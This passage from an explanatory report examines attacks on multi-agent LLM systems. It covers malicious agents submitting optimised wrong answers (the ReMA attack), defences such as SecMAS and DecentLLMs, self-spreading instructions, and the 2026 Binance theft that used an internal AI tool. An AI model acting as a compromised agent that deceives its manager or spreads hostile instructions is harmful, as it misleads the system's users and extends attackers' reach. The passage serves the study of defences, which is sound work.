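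The researchers built systems for education, finance, healthcare, law and news, each with a manager and four groups of ten agents. For each task, they made two agents in one group malicious. An attacker with full knowledge of the system succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing aggregation rules. When the manager only summarised the answers, an attacker without that knowledge still caused a wrong result in 61% of news tasks and the specific wrong result they wanted in 49%.

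Jo's rule, DecentLLMs, was among those that failed. Its judges score each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system takes the geometric median of their scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so that a few dishonest judges have little effect. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the judges were honest and the attacker had to persuade them. The median cannot help when most of the judges are fooled. The table shows how often each attack led to a wrong result, as a range over the five fields.

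| Attack | DecentLLMs | SecMAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious standing instructions | 7–9% | 0% |
| ReMA, no knowledge of the honest answers, rule or manager's model | 47–54% | About 0% |
| ReMA, full knowledge | 90–94% | 0–2% |

SecMAS is the researchers' own rule. It converts every answer into an embedding and chooses the answer that is most similar to a large part of the group. For a group of $m$ agents, of which the designer expects at most $f$ to be malicious, the score of answer $k$ is

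$$S(r_k)=\sum_{l\in N_k}\cos(e_k,e_l),\qquad |N_k|=m-f-2,$$

where $e_k$ is the answer's embedding and $N_k$ is the set of answers most similar to it. With ten agents and $f=2$, each answer is compared with its six closest matches. A malicious answer has only one accomplice, so at least five of the six must come from honest agents. Two attackers who merely agree with each other will therefore score badly.

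The rule also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity above $1-\epsilon$ to the correct one, then the chosen answer satisfies

$$\cos(e,e^*)>1-C^2\epsilon,\qquad C=1+2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

For ten agents and $f=2$, $C^2$ is about 10. If the honest answers all have a similarity above 0.98, the rule guarantees the chosen answer a similarity of only about 0.80. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers who do not know how many attackers to expect could set $f$ to $m/2-1$, which is four for a group of ten. $C^2$ then rises to 25 and the guaranteed similarity falls to 0.50. The rule worked much better in the experiments, but the guarantee allows an answer quite different from the correct one.

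With two malicious agents, SecMAS was vulnerable when $f$ was set to 1 but not when it was set to 2, 3 or 4. The reason is not obvious from the scoring formula, because at $f=1$ every honest answer still has seven other honest answers to match. Without an attack, performance hardly changed with $f$ and was about the same as under the other rules.

Most importantly, SecMAS needs a majority of honest agents that are also good at the task. This held in the experiments, since the system got no tasks wrong without an attack. One model wrote the tasks and another checked that their solutions were correct. On harder questions, honest agents may disagree or share a mistake, so the answer closest to the rest could be wrong even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when honest answers vary in quality.

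Similarity may also miss small changes that matter. In the invoice example, an attacker could submit a payment instruction with one digit of the account number changed. Its embedding would probably be very close to those of the correct answers. The search in ReMA rewards answers that lead the system far from the truth, so it was not designed to find such near-copies. Checking that the account number exactly matches a trusted record would work better.

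The defence also needs several agents for each role, and the invoice system has only one per role. When Wang and colleagues reduced a group to a single malicious agent, the attack succeeded every time, because the manager had no other answers to compare with that agent's.

### Objections to the assumption

Researchers in these studies usually change an agent's instructions or write its answers themselves instead of breaking into it, which makes the experiments easy to run and repeat. This is reasonable for measuring the effect on the other agents, because they see only the messages. Changed instructions can understate the danger, however. Against DecentLLMs, they caused a wrong result in at most 9% of tasks, compared with at least 90% for optimised answers from an attacker with full knowledge. Neither method measures how likely a compromise is.

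Some attacks may also require unrealistic access. An attacker who reads every honest answer before replying has probably already broken into the communication channels. Wang and colleagues accept that this assumption may rarely hold and use it to estimate the worst case. Even their weakest attacker controls two agents in the same group and knows their models and instructions. Poisoning a web page takes far less access, but it usually lets the attacker influence an agent, not fully control it. The Byzantine model therefore assumes that attackers have more control than most demonstrated attacks have achieved. That is acceptable for a guarantee meant to hold in the worst case, but it makes the model a poor forecast of what a typical attacker will do.

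Honest models also make mistakes, which reduce the number of attackers the system can tolerate. Under the classical bound, a system of seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine ones. If each agent independently gets a hard question wrong 30% of the time, three or more will be wrong on about 35% of questions even without an attacker. Jo assumes that honest agents' poor answers stay within a known range, so that only malicious ones look anomalous. That might hold for inserted adverts, but a careful attacker can write an answer that looks like an ordinary mistake. Lee and colleagues treat both mistakes and attacks as Byzantine, which avoids having to tell them apart but requires more agents or more accurate ones.

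Perhaps the most serious problem is that the number of compromised agents can grow. The bounds assume a fixed limit, $f$, but self-copying instructions can compromise more agents during a task. A group of four can tolerate one compromised agent, but the guarantee no longer holds once that agent infects another. Jo's system reduces the risk by having the writers work in parallel without reading one another's answers, and agents within a group also work independently in the system that Wang and colleagues tested. This keeps an infection from spreading through those answers, but not through a source that all the agents read. A designer can choose a larger $f$ but also has to stop the spread, because an infection that reaches every agent exceeds any $f$ smaller than the group.

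### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* reports that North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance's preliminary investigation lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, so the theft is a rare real case to compare with the laboratory work.

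Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes how the attack unfolded. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that manages software on Macs. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets. In September, a different engineer ran malicious code on a company computer as part of a fake job interview. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One held a token, a kind of digital key, for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to log in to the other machine and run the script that began the theft.

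The case is evidence that attackers can turn a company's own AI tool against it and that this can contribute to a very large loss. It also fits one way Wang and colleagues say an attacker might gain control of an agent, which is to break into the computers around it. But the attackers were already inside Binance when they used the tool, so it only extended their access.

Neither outlet explains how the attackers took over the tool, what it was allowed to do or whether it was an LLM agent. Neither suggests that it was part of a multi-agent system or that one agent deceived another. The theft therefore cannot confirm the experimental findings on poisoned memory, hijacked messages or dishonest voters, and a single case cannot show how often agents are compromised.

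The security executive Ori Segal considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the new part of the hack. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, he said the other steps, including the infected software, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions, did not require a language model. A vote among agents would not have fixed any of these. Tighter deployment permissions might have limited the damage regardless of how the attackers reached the engineers' computers.
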